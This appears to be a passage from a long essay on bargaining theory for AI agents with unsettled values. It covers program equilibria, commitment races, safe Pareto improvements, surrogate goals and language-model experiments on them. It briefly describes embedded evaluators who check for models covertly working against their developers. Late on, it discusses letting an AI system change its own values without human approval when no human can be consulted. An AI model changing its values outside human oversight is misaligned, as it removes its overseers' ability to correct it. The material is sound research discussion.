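With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both players submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else will face a defector and can get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

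*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even an agent that considers only the causal effects of its actions can submit such a program, because the other program reads it and responds. Submitting one therefore doesn't require an unusual theory of rational choice, which helps an agent that has settled neither its decision theory nor its values.

The program is fragile, however, because two players who write the same rule with different variable names will defect against each other. If an undecided agent's code includes its current statement of values, v, then whenever it revises v, its code stops matching its partner's and cooperation ends. The agent could avoid this by keeping its bargaining rule in a separate module and submitting only that, or by using a program that checks how the other program behaves instead of how it is written.

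One program of this kind cooperates if it can prove from the code that the other will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two such programs can cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time to search, both programs find the proof and cooperate.

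In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another version that uses simulation. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other without end. If ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations stops after twenty steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on back to the start. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only one time in twenty, so the defector averages 1.1, when it could have had 2 by cooperating. The small unconditional chance of cooperation serves the same purpose as the two boats that each country retired regardless of what the other did.

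All these programs need code that rivals can read and that determines what the agent will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that existing systems could not meet these requirements. Reading a language model's code would reveal little about how it will act, since its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. But an AI system might hand the negotiation to something simpler. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests that it could deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

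### Too many stable agreements

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet generalized the idea in what they called a commitment folk theorem. Game theorists use "folk theorem" for results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program or a contract. The device carries out its part of a target plan if the other player's device is the one the plan calls for, and punishes the other player if it isn't. With suitable devices, almost any feasible plan can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure while the other tried to hold its payoff down.

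In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can always secure 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation can be stable, but so can many lopsided plans. Suppose Ana's device requires that both cooperate three quarters of the time and that she alone defects in the remaining quarter, as decided by a random signal both can see. She would average 2.25 and Ben 1.5. Ben does better by accepting than by refusing, which would get him 1. But he could submit a device that requires the same advantage for himself. If they submit these devices at the same time, the devices are incompatible, so both punish and each player gets 1.

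*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, everyone prefers the same outcome to the present one and needs only an assurance that the others will do their part. In a bargaining problem, they disagree about which outcome to aim for. Matching can solve a collective action problem but does little to solve a bargaining problem, because the agent still has to choose the plan that its device will reward. Equal shares could supply that plan, but they bring the difficulties of measurement with them.

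DiGiovanni and Clifton extended the theorem to players with private information. In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If the first thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, and the second goes to war if it is strong. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two locations is its weak point, and the first country could then attack there. So it keeps them out, and the two fight a war that both would rather avoid. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, the players can match disclosures as well as actions. The second country's device admits inspectors only if the first country's device rules out attacking the weak point.

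An undecided agent could use such a device to show its candidate values only to rivals that had committed not to use them to choose threats. But the theorem assumes that players already have private facts to disclose and can't lie about them. An agent that is still deliberating can disclose its candidates, but it has no conclusion to disclose yet.

### How slow detection defeats the rule

Matching over time depends on noticing what the rival does. Suppose two civilizations, an agent and its rival, agree not to seize unclaimed territory while the agent deliberates about its values. The rival secretly breaks the pact and gains G per period until the agent detects this after L periods. The agent then takes the territory back and seizes some in return, leaving the rival worse off by C in every later period than it would have been under the pact.

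Let d be the rival's discount factor, meaning that it values a gain one period later at d times the same gain now. Its total gain before detection is G(1 + d + … + dᴸ⁻¹), or G(1 − dᴸ)/(1 − d). Its total loss afterwards is Cdᴸ/(1 − d). Matching therefore deters the rival if

G(1 − dᴸ) ≤ Cdᴸ.

With d = 0.9, G = 3 and C = 2, the totals are as follows.

| Periods until detection | Gain before detection | Loss afterwards | Deterred? |
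|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 18.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.7 | 16.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 8.1 | 14.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 10.3 | 13.1 | Yes |
| 5 | 12.3 | 11.8 | No |

The agent could compensate for slower detection with a harsher response. At a lag of five periods, raising C from 2 to 2.1 is enough, but at ten periods C would have to be about 5.6. A more patient rival is easier to deter. If its discount factor d were 0.95, matching would still work at a lag of nine periods. If d stayed at 0.9 but the rival saw a one in ten chance each period that some outside event would end the pact, its effective discount factor would be 0.81, and matching would fail at a lag of three periods.

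L also includes the time the agent takes to confirm its suspicions and act on them. An agent that deliberates slowly therefore has good reason to fix its response in advance. But if it acts on weak evidence, it may retaliate against a rival that has kept the pact, and if that rival also matches, it will retaliate in turn.

The inequality assumes that the agent can reverse the seizure. Suppose instead that the rival keeps the territory and continues to gain 3 per period, while the agent can still impose the penalty of 2. The rival is then ahead by 1 per period even if the agent detects the seizure immediately. To deter the rival, the agent would need to impose a penalty of at least 3 with no delay, or about 4.6 with a delay of four periods. The agent may not be able to impose that much through strict matching. If the rival has taken nine tenths of the territory, the agent can take only one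 tenth in reply.

The agent would do better to match preparations. For example, it could respond when the rival builds ships for settlers, before any settlers land. But ships have other uses, and the earlier the agent responds, the more often it will respond to something innocent.

### The exploitable retreat

Agents may want to promise to lower a firm demand if it clashes with the other side's. This could prevent the kind of accident DiGiovanni describes, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. The two demands then add up to 120 per cent of the resource.

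Such a promise reverses the logic of matching, because the agent concedes when its rival has not. Suppose the agent demands 50 per cent and promises to drop to 40 if the demands clash. If the demands still clashed, the two would fight, which would be worth 20 to the rival. Without the promise, the rival would demand 60 instead of 50 only if it thought the agent was more than 75 per cent likely to back down. With the promise, any rival that has read the policy knows the agent will back down and can demand 60, so the agent is in effect asking for only 40.

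DiGiovanni finds this fault in an algorithm he and colleagues published in 2024, which offered a fallback unconditionally. The remedy is to offer the fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder against agents that offer one. A rival that would have demanded 60 anyway would then get 60, but one that raised its demand from 50 because of the fallback would face conflict, so it has no reason to raise it.

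To apply this condition, the agent has to know what the rival would have demanded without the promise. If the rival's policy is a readable program, the agent could run it against a copy of its own policy with the promise deleted and compare the results, but it can't do this with a government. Programs that renegotiate after a clash need a similar safeguard. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't, because each step down also leaves the rival with less.

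### Europe's conditional climate offer

Governments have made matching offers without being able to read each other's code. In legislation adopted in April 2009, the European Union committed itself unconditionally to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 20 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. It offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed themselves to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

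The word "comparable" did not specify how to compare one country's cut with another's. Around the time of the Copenhagen climate conference that December, the United States offered a cut of about 17 per cent from its 2005 level. Measured from 1990, this was about 4 per cent, far less than the 20 per cent Europe had offered unconditionally. But European emissions had already fallen between 1990 and 2005, partly because heavy industry had collapsed in the former communist countries. Measured from 2005, Europe's offer was about 14 per cent, less than the American one. Governments could also have compared the cost of the cuts or emissions per person, and each measure would have favoured some countries over others.

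In May 2010 the European Commission concluded that other countries had not met the conditions, and the EU never adopted the 30 per cent target for 2020. Its emissions in 2020 were nevertheless about 31 per cent below the 1990 level. The pandemic accounts for some of this, but emissions had already fallen by about a quarter by 2019. The EU made roughly the cut it had offered without getting the commitments it had asked for in return.

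### OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have ongoing access to a company, much as its employees do, to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would do the same. The two companies needed to agree only on the access they would allow, not on what AI is ultimately for.

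Anthropic reported some progress a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). The company said it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, whose tasks and terms differ considerably.

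| Assessor | Main task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six staff for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

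The assessors have access to unreleased models, training data and some staff interviews, but employees have much more access. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can ask for others. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual team members. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI replied to such criticism that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

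Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

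Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge, and on the reported terms he is right. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in late September, and didn't mention the pledge. OpenAI had matched Anthropic's words almost at once, but it acted later, and by late November it had done only part of what it promised.

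It is hard to say exactly how much weaker, because there is no standard measure of "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the value of embedded evaluation depends on the evaluators' access, their resources and how much their findings count in the company's decisions. A company could match a rival on one of these but not the others. Anthropic's own arrangements are also open to dispute. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

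Anthropic made its commitment unconditionally, so it has nothing to withhold if OpenAI does less. A strict matching rule would require Anthropic to cut METR's access to the level OpenAI allows, but that would only make Anthropic harder to check as well.

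## When two firm policies collide

Refusing extortion, dividing fairly and matching a rival's conduct all work by changing what the rival can expect to gain. They can't influence a rival that fixed its policy before it learned of them. That rival may ignore the agent's rule, or it may have committed itself to punishing anyone who adopts such a rule. If committing early gives an advantage, every agent will want to choose its rule first, and the commitment race will start again, this time over rules. The rules were meant to let agents escape that race, so this problem threatens all of them.

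### How many early rivals a rule can survive

Suppose an agent and a rival are dividing 100 units of a resource. Rivals would like 60, and a fight is worth 20 to each side. If everyone knows that the agent yields, every rival demands 60 and the agent gets 40. If everyone knows that it always insists on 50, rivals that are still free to choose settle for 50, but those that have already committed to 60 fight. Let e be the proportion of rivals that committed early. The agent then averages

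50(1 − e) + 20e,

which is more than 40 only if e is below one third. If a fight is worth −100 to each side, e has to be below one fifteenth.

Yudkowsky's rule of sometimes accepting unfair offers does much better. When a fight is worth 20, the agent accepts a demand for 60 just under 75 per cent of the time, which is low enough that no rival gains by making that demand. Against an early rival, the agent averages 35 instead of 20. The table shows how many early rivals there can be before each rule does worse than yielding.

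| Value of a fight to each side | Always insist on 50 | Accept 60 some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 67% |
| −100 | 7% | 53% |

The second row looks reassuring because the rival also dreads a terrible fight, so the agent can deter the rival by refusing only about 6 per cent of the time. But if a fight is worth −100 to the agent and still 20 to the rival, the 53 per cent falls to 22. An agent that is undecided about its values may be in that position under one candidate set of values but not under another, for example if the fight would destroy a forest.

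### Whose idea of fairness?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. An agent that follows his rule can ignore how early a rival committed. He is also suspicious of any argument in which the agent that has thought less beats the one that has thought more. He expects very capable agents to find something better.

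Martín Soto, who has written about the limits of updateless policies, disagrees. He asks why holding to one's own idea of fairness should persuade a rival to adopt it. The rival might even punish every idea of fairness that differs too much from its own.

Yudkowsky's rule gives a rival nothing extra for committing early or for predicting others better. This is a view about what should count in a division, even though it seems neutral, and a rival could reject it. A civilization that spent centuries learning to predict its neighbours might think it had earned a larger share, much as a company expects a return on its research. It could then commit to punishing anyone who refused to reward it. If the agent adopts a rule for punishing the punishers, the rival can adopt a rule to counter that too. The parties could try to agree on a procedure for settling conflicts between ideas of fairness, but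 they may already have committed to different procedures.

This doesn't make Yudkowsky's rule a bad one. Any policy, even yielding, can meet a rival that has committed to punishing it, so an agent can't choose a policy based on that possibility alone. It needs to consider which commitments its rivals are likely to have made.

### Rivals that do not respond to incentives

DiGiovanni objected that Kokotajlo's classifier protects an agent only from rivals that respond to incentives. A rival that carries out its threat against an agent known to refuse may still be acting sensibly. It committed itself when it still thought the agent might yield, and it may avoid reconsidering because a party known to compromise loses bargaining power.

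Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni agree that refusing to yield prevents exploitation but not harm. They disagree about how often that harm would occur. Kokotajlo points out that agents already have evolved or learned defences. Once an agent understands the race, it also has a reason to stop being the sort of agent that yields to whoever commits first, which reduces what bullies can win. People also have long experience of oaths and norms of fairness, and later agents can learn from the record. DiGiovanni agrees that commitments to pointless punishment are probably rare, since an agent would need to have very little to lose, but adds that nobody knows what misaligned AI systems might prefer.

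The researcher who first described updateless decision theory is less hopeful. People often give in to threats, including empty ones, and AI systems that learn from people may do the same. Threats between such systems may also be unlike any that people have faced. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and doubts that it has a good solution even in theory.

The asymmetries probably keep e low. But always refusing is a bad policy for an agent that values a fight at −100 if even one rival in ten commits early. Kokotajlo still treats the problem as one of his highest priorities.

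Soto doubts that superintelligent agents would all arrive at the same rule, because agents that begin with different assumptions needn't reach the same conclusions, however much they observe. Even if they did, they would have to do so before committing. In Kokotajlo's example of two AGIs locked into war, each could eventually see that the other's formula was reasonable and still be unable to abandon its own.

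Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could gain time by resolving not to think in detail about what hostile agents may have committed to until it has found a good bargaining strategy. This suits an undecided agent, which wants to keep thinking about other matters anyway, but a rival could still announce a commitment. DiGiovanni would also leave most of the choice of strategy to more capable future AI systems. He thinks the urgent task is to make clashes between firm policies less damaging.

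### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Parties in a dispute often can't agree on one, because each compares the proposal with the outcome it expected. If each driver in Chicken expects the other to swerve, neither wants to toss a coin to decide who swerves.

A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty by improving on every outcome the parties might have reached. Let p be the list of policies they would otherwise follow, and uᵢ(p) the payoff to party i. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define a safe Pareto improvement as a transformation f for which

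uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every party i and every p under consideration, with a strict gain for at least one party in at least one case. The parties don't need to predict how they would have bargained. Nor do they need to agree on what is fair, so Ana and Ben could adopt one without choosing between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the original version in unpublished work in 2016. He and Vincent Conitzer published the general theory in 2022. In their setting, people have representatives play a game for them and can change the representatives' instructions before play begins.

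### Surrogate goals

The original version was the surrogate goal, a goal added to an agent so that others threaten it instead of what the agent really cares about. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), a woman who fears death threats comes to care just as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist follows through, the result is a sphere rather than her death.

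Suppose Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. When she demands $1,000 and threatens to press it, Bob's AI agent pays 60 per cent of the time. Bob now instructs the agent to treat a threat by Alice to burn $490 of her own money exactly as it would treat a threat to press the button.

| | Threat to press the button | Threat to burn $490 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | $400 | $404 |
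| Bob's average loss | $4,600 | $600 |

Alice slightly prefers the new threat because carrying it out costs her $10 less. Bob pays as often as before but no longer risks his $10,000. Alice has no reason to resist the change because, unlike a commitment never to pay, it takes nothing from her.

The substitute works only if the agent responds to it as it would to the real threat. If the agent pays less than about 59.7 per cent of the time when Alice threatens to burn money, she does better with the button. If it pays 80 per cent of the time, she gains $702 per threat, and other people will want to threaten Bob too. DiGiovanni suggests making the substitute noticeably cheaper for the threatener, to compensate for the risk that the target won't take it as seriously as promised. If Alice has to burn only $400, she prefers the substitute as long as the agent pays at least 57.1 per cent of the time.

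If platinum becomes cheap, anyone can also threaten to make the sphere. Baumann therefore recommends a substitute that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the real goal, but otherwise has nothing in common with it. Preventing murder would be a poor substitute for one's own survival, because a death threat would target both. The substitute should also matter only when someone uses it to make a threat. Otherwise the agent might waste resources preventing spheres that nobody is using as a threat.

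### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Two parties that can't avoid a clash could agree to simulate it. Suppose two countries would fight over a territory worth 100. War would do 20 worth of damage to each, and the first would win 60 per cent of the time, so on average the first would get 40 and the second 20. If they instead held a lottery with the same odds, they would get 60 and 40 on average. They don't have to agree about who deserves the territory, but they do have to trust the simulation, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its army's strength when supplying the data. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

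A renegotiation program is a bargaining policy with such a fallback. It plays its original policy, and if that leads to conflict with another renegotiation program, each program proposes a less destructive outcome. If the proposals match, both sides carry out that outcome.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents are negotiating over which values to give a successor they are building together. A demands 50 per cent of the successor's values whatever happens. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Neither gives way, so B triggers the device. The outcome changes if both adopt renegotiation programs. Each program makes the same demand as before but proposes that, if the demands clash, both agents try to take control without using doomsday devices. The demands still clash and the agents still struggle for control, but nobody triggers the device. If only one agent adopts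 such a program, B still triggers it.

A hasn't gained any bargaining power. It still faces a rival that wants 80 per cent, and it may lose the struggle. The fallback removes only the most destructive part of the conflict.

Like the exploitable retreat, a fallback could backfire if B demands 80 per cent only because A has offered it. A should therefore agree to the fallback only if B would have made the same demand had A not taken part. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence.

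He also considers a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which requires B to make the same demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that A would not take part. An agent could meet the first condition but fail this one if it demanded 60 per cent from every rival, whether or not that rival accepts a fallback, but only because it expected most of them to accept one. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

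Suppose a fallback would raise the value of a fight from −100 to 20 in the calculation that opened this section. Refusing every unfair demand would then be worthwhile even with many more rivals that commit early, but only if those rivals accept the fallback. If one rival in ten has committed early and won't accept it, an agent that always refuses averages only 35, less than the 40 it would get by yielding to everyone. The agent should therefore value fights with such rivals at −100 when it chooses its rule.

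### What the parties can guarantee themselves

Even if everyone wants a fallback, they may want different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. It could reproduce the original quarrel, since each party will prefer the fallback that favours it most.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem for programs that read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. The first employer gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, while the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Both employers get 1 from slot 3, and nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Both assistants may insist on their own employer's favourite slot, each thinking the other will probably give way, and then there is no meeting.

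The researchers first show that any fallback of this kind is a safe Pareto improvement if everyone adopts it. They then show that, given certain beliefs about how others will respond, each party does at least as well by using some renegotiation program as by using none. Their main theorem concerns the least a party would get from any efficient outcome, which in the example is 1 for each party. Under similar assumptions, a party loses nothing by adopting a program that secures at least this much for both sides when the other party does the same.

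To secure it, the first assistant offers to accept any fallback that gives the second employer exactly 1 and its own employer at least 1. The second employer could have had 1 by conceding completely, so its assistant gains nothing by holding out for the fallback. The second assistant makes the equivalent offer. Each has proposed a set of outcomes, so the assistants don't need to guess the same one. The sets overlap at (1, 1), and the employers meet in slot 3.

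The theorem therefore guarantees that nobody does worse than by conceding fully. This guarantee can matter a great deal if the alternative is a doomsday device, but it doesn't ensure a fair share. When parties divide a pie, the efficient outcomes include those in which one party gets everything, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The researchers also prove that parties may get no more than this minimum, even if they keep renegotiating. An undecided civilization with this guarantee might avoid a ruinous war over unclaimed territory but still get none of the territory.

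The guarantee relies on several assumptions:

- **Simultaneous commitment.** Each party chooses its program without being able to influence the others' choices. In a commitment race, parties try to influence one another by committing first and announcing it. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument survives without this assumption, but the researchers still need to check.
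- **Beliefs about parties that opt out.** Each party must be certain that rivals won't bargain harder against it because it is willing to renegotiate. A rival that demanded more would disqualify itself from a properly conditional fallback, but it may not examine policies that closely. It may simply demand more from anyone who uses fallbacks at all.
- **Verifiable counterfactuals.** Each party must be able to check how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances. Without this, it can't tell whether its offer of a fallback has raised the other's demand.

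The theorem also shows only that a party loses nothing in expectation by offering the fallback, so the researchers must assume that parties offer it when they are indifferent. That is reasonable for a party that sees even a small chance of conflict, but the smallest cost of writing or verifying the program could lead a party not to offer it.

### Oesterheld's justification gap

Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the theory, and DiGiovanni restates it more generally. A safe Pareto improvement is better than what the parties would have done by default, but not necessarily better than everything else they could do. Bob's surrogate goal costs him $600 per threat instead of $4,600. But if he can convince Alice that his agent cares about burnt money, perhaps he could also convince her that it will never pay. She would then make no threat, and he would lose nothing. It is unclear why he should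 treat paying 60 per cent of the time as the starting point.

One answer is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to refuse threats. Baumann's reason for this order is that people who profit from threats lose out when someone refuses, and they may punish refusal to discourage others. If the surrogate goal is already in place, they may direct that punishment at the surrogate too.

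DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a change that improves on any original policies, including a flat refusal to pay. With such a change, the agent doesn't have to choose between a firm rule and a safe Pareto improvement, because it can keep the rule and add a fallback for cases where the rule fails to deter. This is the more useful answer for an undecided agent if the theorem's assumptions hold.

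### Promises that others can check afterwards

Governments and people can't submit their reasoning as readable code, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that don't require it. They use only promises that others can check by watching what happens, so courts or reputation could enforce them. In a token game, the parties first promise to carry out a particular plan for each combination of moves. Each party then writes down a move, and they reveal the moves together, which has no effect except to determine which plan they must carry out.

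*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken in which the players can also pay each other. The first player's payoff is listed first.

| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
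| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The extra value comes from an option that gives the first player 8 and the second player nothing, which the second player would never choose alone. In the token game, the players promise to use this option and share the 8 whenever at least one of them writes "swerve". If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance that they really crash and a 7 in 12 chance that they both swerve.

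Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, so the incentives are the same. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the other player has less than a one-in-six chance of daring. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people play two games with the same structure in the same way. If so, each player does at least as well in the token game as in the original, however they would have played the original.

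When the players have no extra value to share, they may be able to sell the risk of a crash. Without the extra option, every outcome except the crash gives them a total of 6. They promise that if both write "dare", they will pay an outsider 24 instead of crashing, which leaves them with −9 each, as before. The outsider buys this promise in advance, and the players split the price. If the outsider thinks each player has a one in six chance of daring, the promise is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. The players stay just as cautious because a clash is just as bad for them, but the outsider now receives what they lose.

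Sauerberg and Oesterheld also searched for such improvements in random two-player games, generating 50,000 games for each size from three to nine moves per player. In token games, improvements were much more common and larger when the players could pay each other. But payments also gave the players more ways to divide the gain, which tended to make it harder to agree on one.

Token games are less suitable for an undecided agent, because the parties have to know their payoffs to keep the incentives the same. Suppose the first player later decides that a crash would destroy something precious and is worth −50 to it. The lottery is then worth about −19, but it would have to be worth −22.5 to preserve the incentives. The player should now dare in the token game if the other player's chance of daring is below 4.3 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent in the original game. This small distortion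 makes a clash slightly more likely, and a larger change in values could produce a larger distortion.

### Tests on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. It used 101 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. A model with a well-calibrated surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats.

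Explaining the idea to the model in a prompt worked much worse than either fine-tuning (further training on examples) or a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model first decides whether the message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it translates this into the corresponding ordinary threat, then responds to the translation in a fresh context, where it can't see that the original threat was harmless. This procedure also had the fewest side effects, because the model handles every other message as usual.

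The tests used old models: the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and generated the scenarios with GPT-4. They also had to adjust their prompts to get useful behaviour to imitate, because in early trials some models never gave in to any threat, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The experiments measured only the target's responses, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe the target had the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead.

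Newer models may not understand the underlying ideas much better. DiGiovanni reports in a 2026 research agenda that, in his group's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. The group plans to test whether models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements.

### What an undecided agent can adopt early

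An undecided agent can adopt a fallback more easily than a rule of division, because a fallback requires it to know much less about its values. To prefer a struggle without doomsday devices to one with them, the agent only has to rank two outcomes, and the ranking would be the same under most plausible candidates for v. Such a fallback should therefore pass the acceptance test more easily than a flat refusal. The outcome of a simulated war depends on what each side can do, which the agent can estimate while v is blank.

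Surrogate goals are a harder case. Baumann notes that nobody can threaten an indeterminate goal, so if the agent left its surrogate open as well, threateners would go back to threatening the original goal. The surrogate therefore has to be definite even though the agent's values aren't. But a definite surrogate may attract more threats. A rival that doesn't know whether the agent cares about a wetland may hesitate to threaten it, but would know exactly what to threaten if the agent had a definite surrogate.

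The agent could solve part of this by adopting a rule that it will treat a threat to burn a given amount of money as it would treat a threat to destroy the wetland. Its response would then change with its view of the wetland. The agent still has to decide which real threat each surrogate stands for, and the threat a rival would otherwise have made depends on what the rival believes the agent values. If the agent decides that the wetland is replaceable but keeps making large concessions to protect its surrogate, it is making those concessions to prevent something it no longer fears.

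Deliberation could also remove the surrogate altogether, because an agent that examines its values carefully will see no deeper reason to care about burnt money or platinum spheres. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal has reason to replace it with another surrogate, since it now cares about the first. An undecided agent can reduce this risk by putting the translation in its bargaining policy, π, rather than in its statement of values, v, so that reflection can revise v without changing the translation.

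The agent also has to avoid ruling these options out, which some of the safeguards suggested earlier for bargaining rules could do by accident. If revised rules apply only to disputes that begin after the revision, an agent can't add a fallback to a dispute that has already started. A rule against ever improving an offer to a party that makes threats would prevent renegotiation with the rivals most likely to cause a disaster.

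DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible protection against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

The order of commitments may matter too. Someone who sets an AI system's demands, knowing that a surrogate goal will later draw any threats away from what they care about, has little to lose by setting them high. Rivals that foresee this have a reason to reject the surrogate goal. If the system instead adopts the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own demands, it will already care about the threats it will face when it chooses. An undecided agent should therefore settle its fallbacks before it announces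 any firm demand, despite the pressure to commit to its demands first.

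## Whether an agent that may change its mind will be believed

Rules and fallbacks influence rivals only if the rivals expect the agent to keep to them. Creating that expectation is especially hard for an undecided agent, because everyone knows it may revise even its deepest aims. A rival can reasonably wonder whether an agent that is free to change what it wants will also change how it bargains. The argument's third premise was that rivals can still find the agent's rules credible.

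### Three reasons to doubt a rule

Suppose Bob is still choosing among several candidate values and announces that no threat will ever make him pay. Alice has the button that would destroy his $10,000. She might expect him to pay her $1,000 anyway, for any of three reasons.

One reason for doubt is that Bob may be tempted to break his rule. He adopted it when nobody was threatening him, and once Alice is about to carry out a threat, paying $1,000 looks cheap. Agents with settled values face this problem too, as the American government did when it secretly broke its rule against concessions to hostage-takers.

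Bob may also break the rule because he has sincerely reconsidered it. He may come to believe that his money could save something irreplaceable, and that keeping a rule about threats isn't worth losing it. This is harder to guard against, because stopping him from breaking the rule may also stop him from acting on what he has learned.

Alice may also argue him into an exception, a tactic Schelling called casuistry. She could call the payment a fee, or point out that he made the rule to discourage repeated threats and that she will never meet him again.

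Small doubts of each kind add up. If Alice thinks each of the three has an independent 15 per cent chance of making Bob pay, she puts the chance that he pays at about 39 per cent. Her threat is worth making whenever that chance is above one third, so she has reason to make it.

Bob could sign a contract that makes him forfeit $20,000 if he ever pays a threatener. That would end the temptation, but it would also punish him for breaking the rule after reflection showed him that he should. Wording the rule precisely would give Alice less to argue about, but would also make it more likely to fit badly in a case Bob didn't foresee.

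### Is it rational to keep a costly commitment?

Temptation would matter less if a rational agent had good reason to keep its rule even when it would gain by breaking it. Parfit thought it had no such reason, so he called the slave's fatal refusal of the coconut irrational. An agent that agrees with Parfit can resist temptation only by giving itself a disposition whose results it considers irrational. It must then leave the disposition alone, which is awkward for an agent that regularly examines its own motives.

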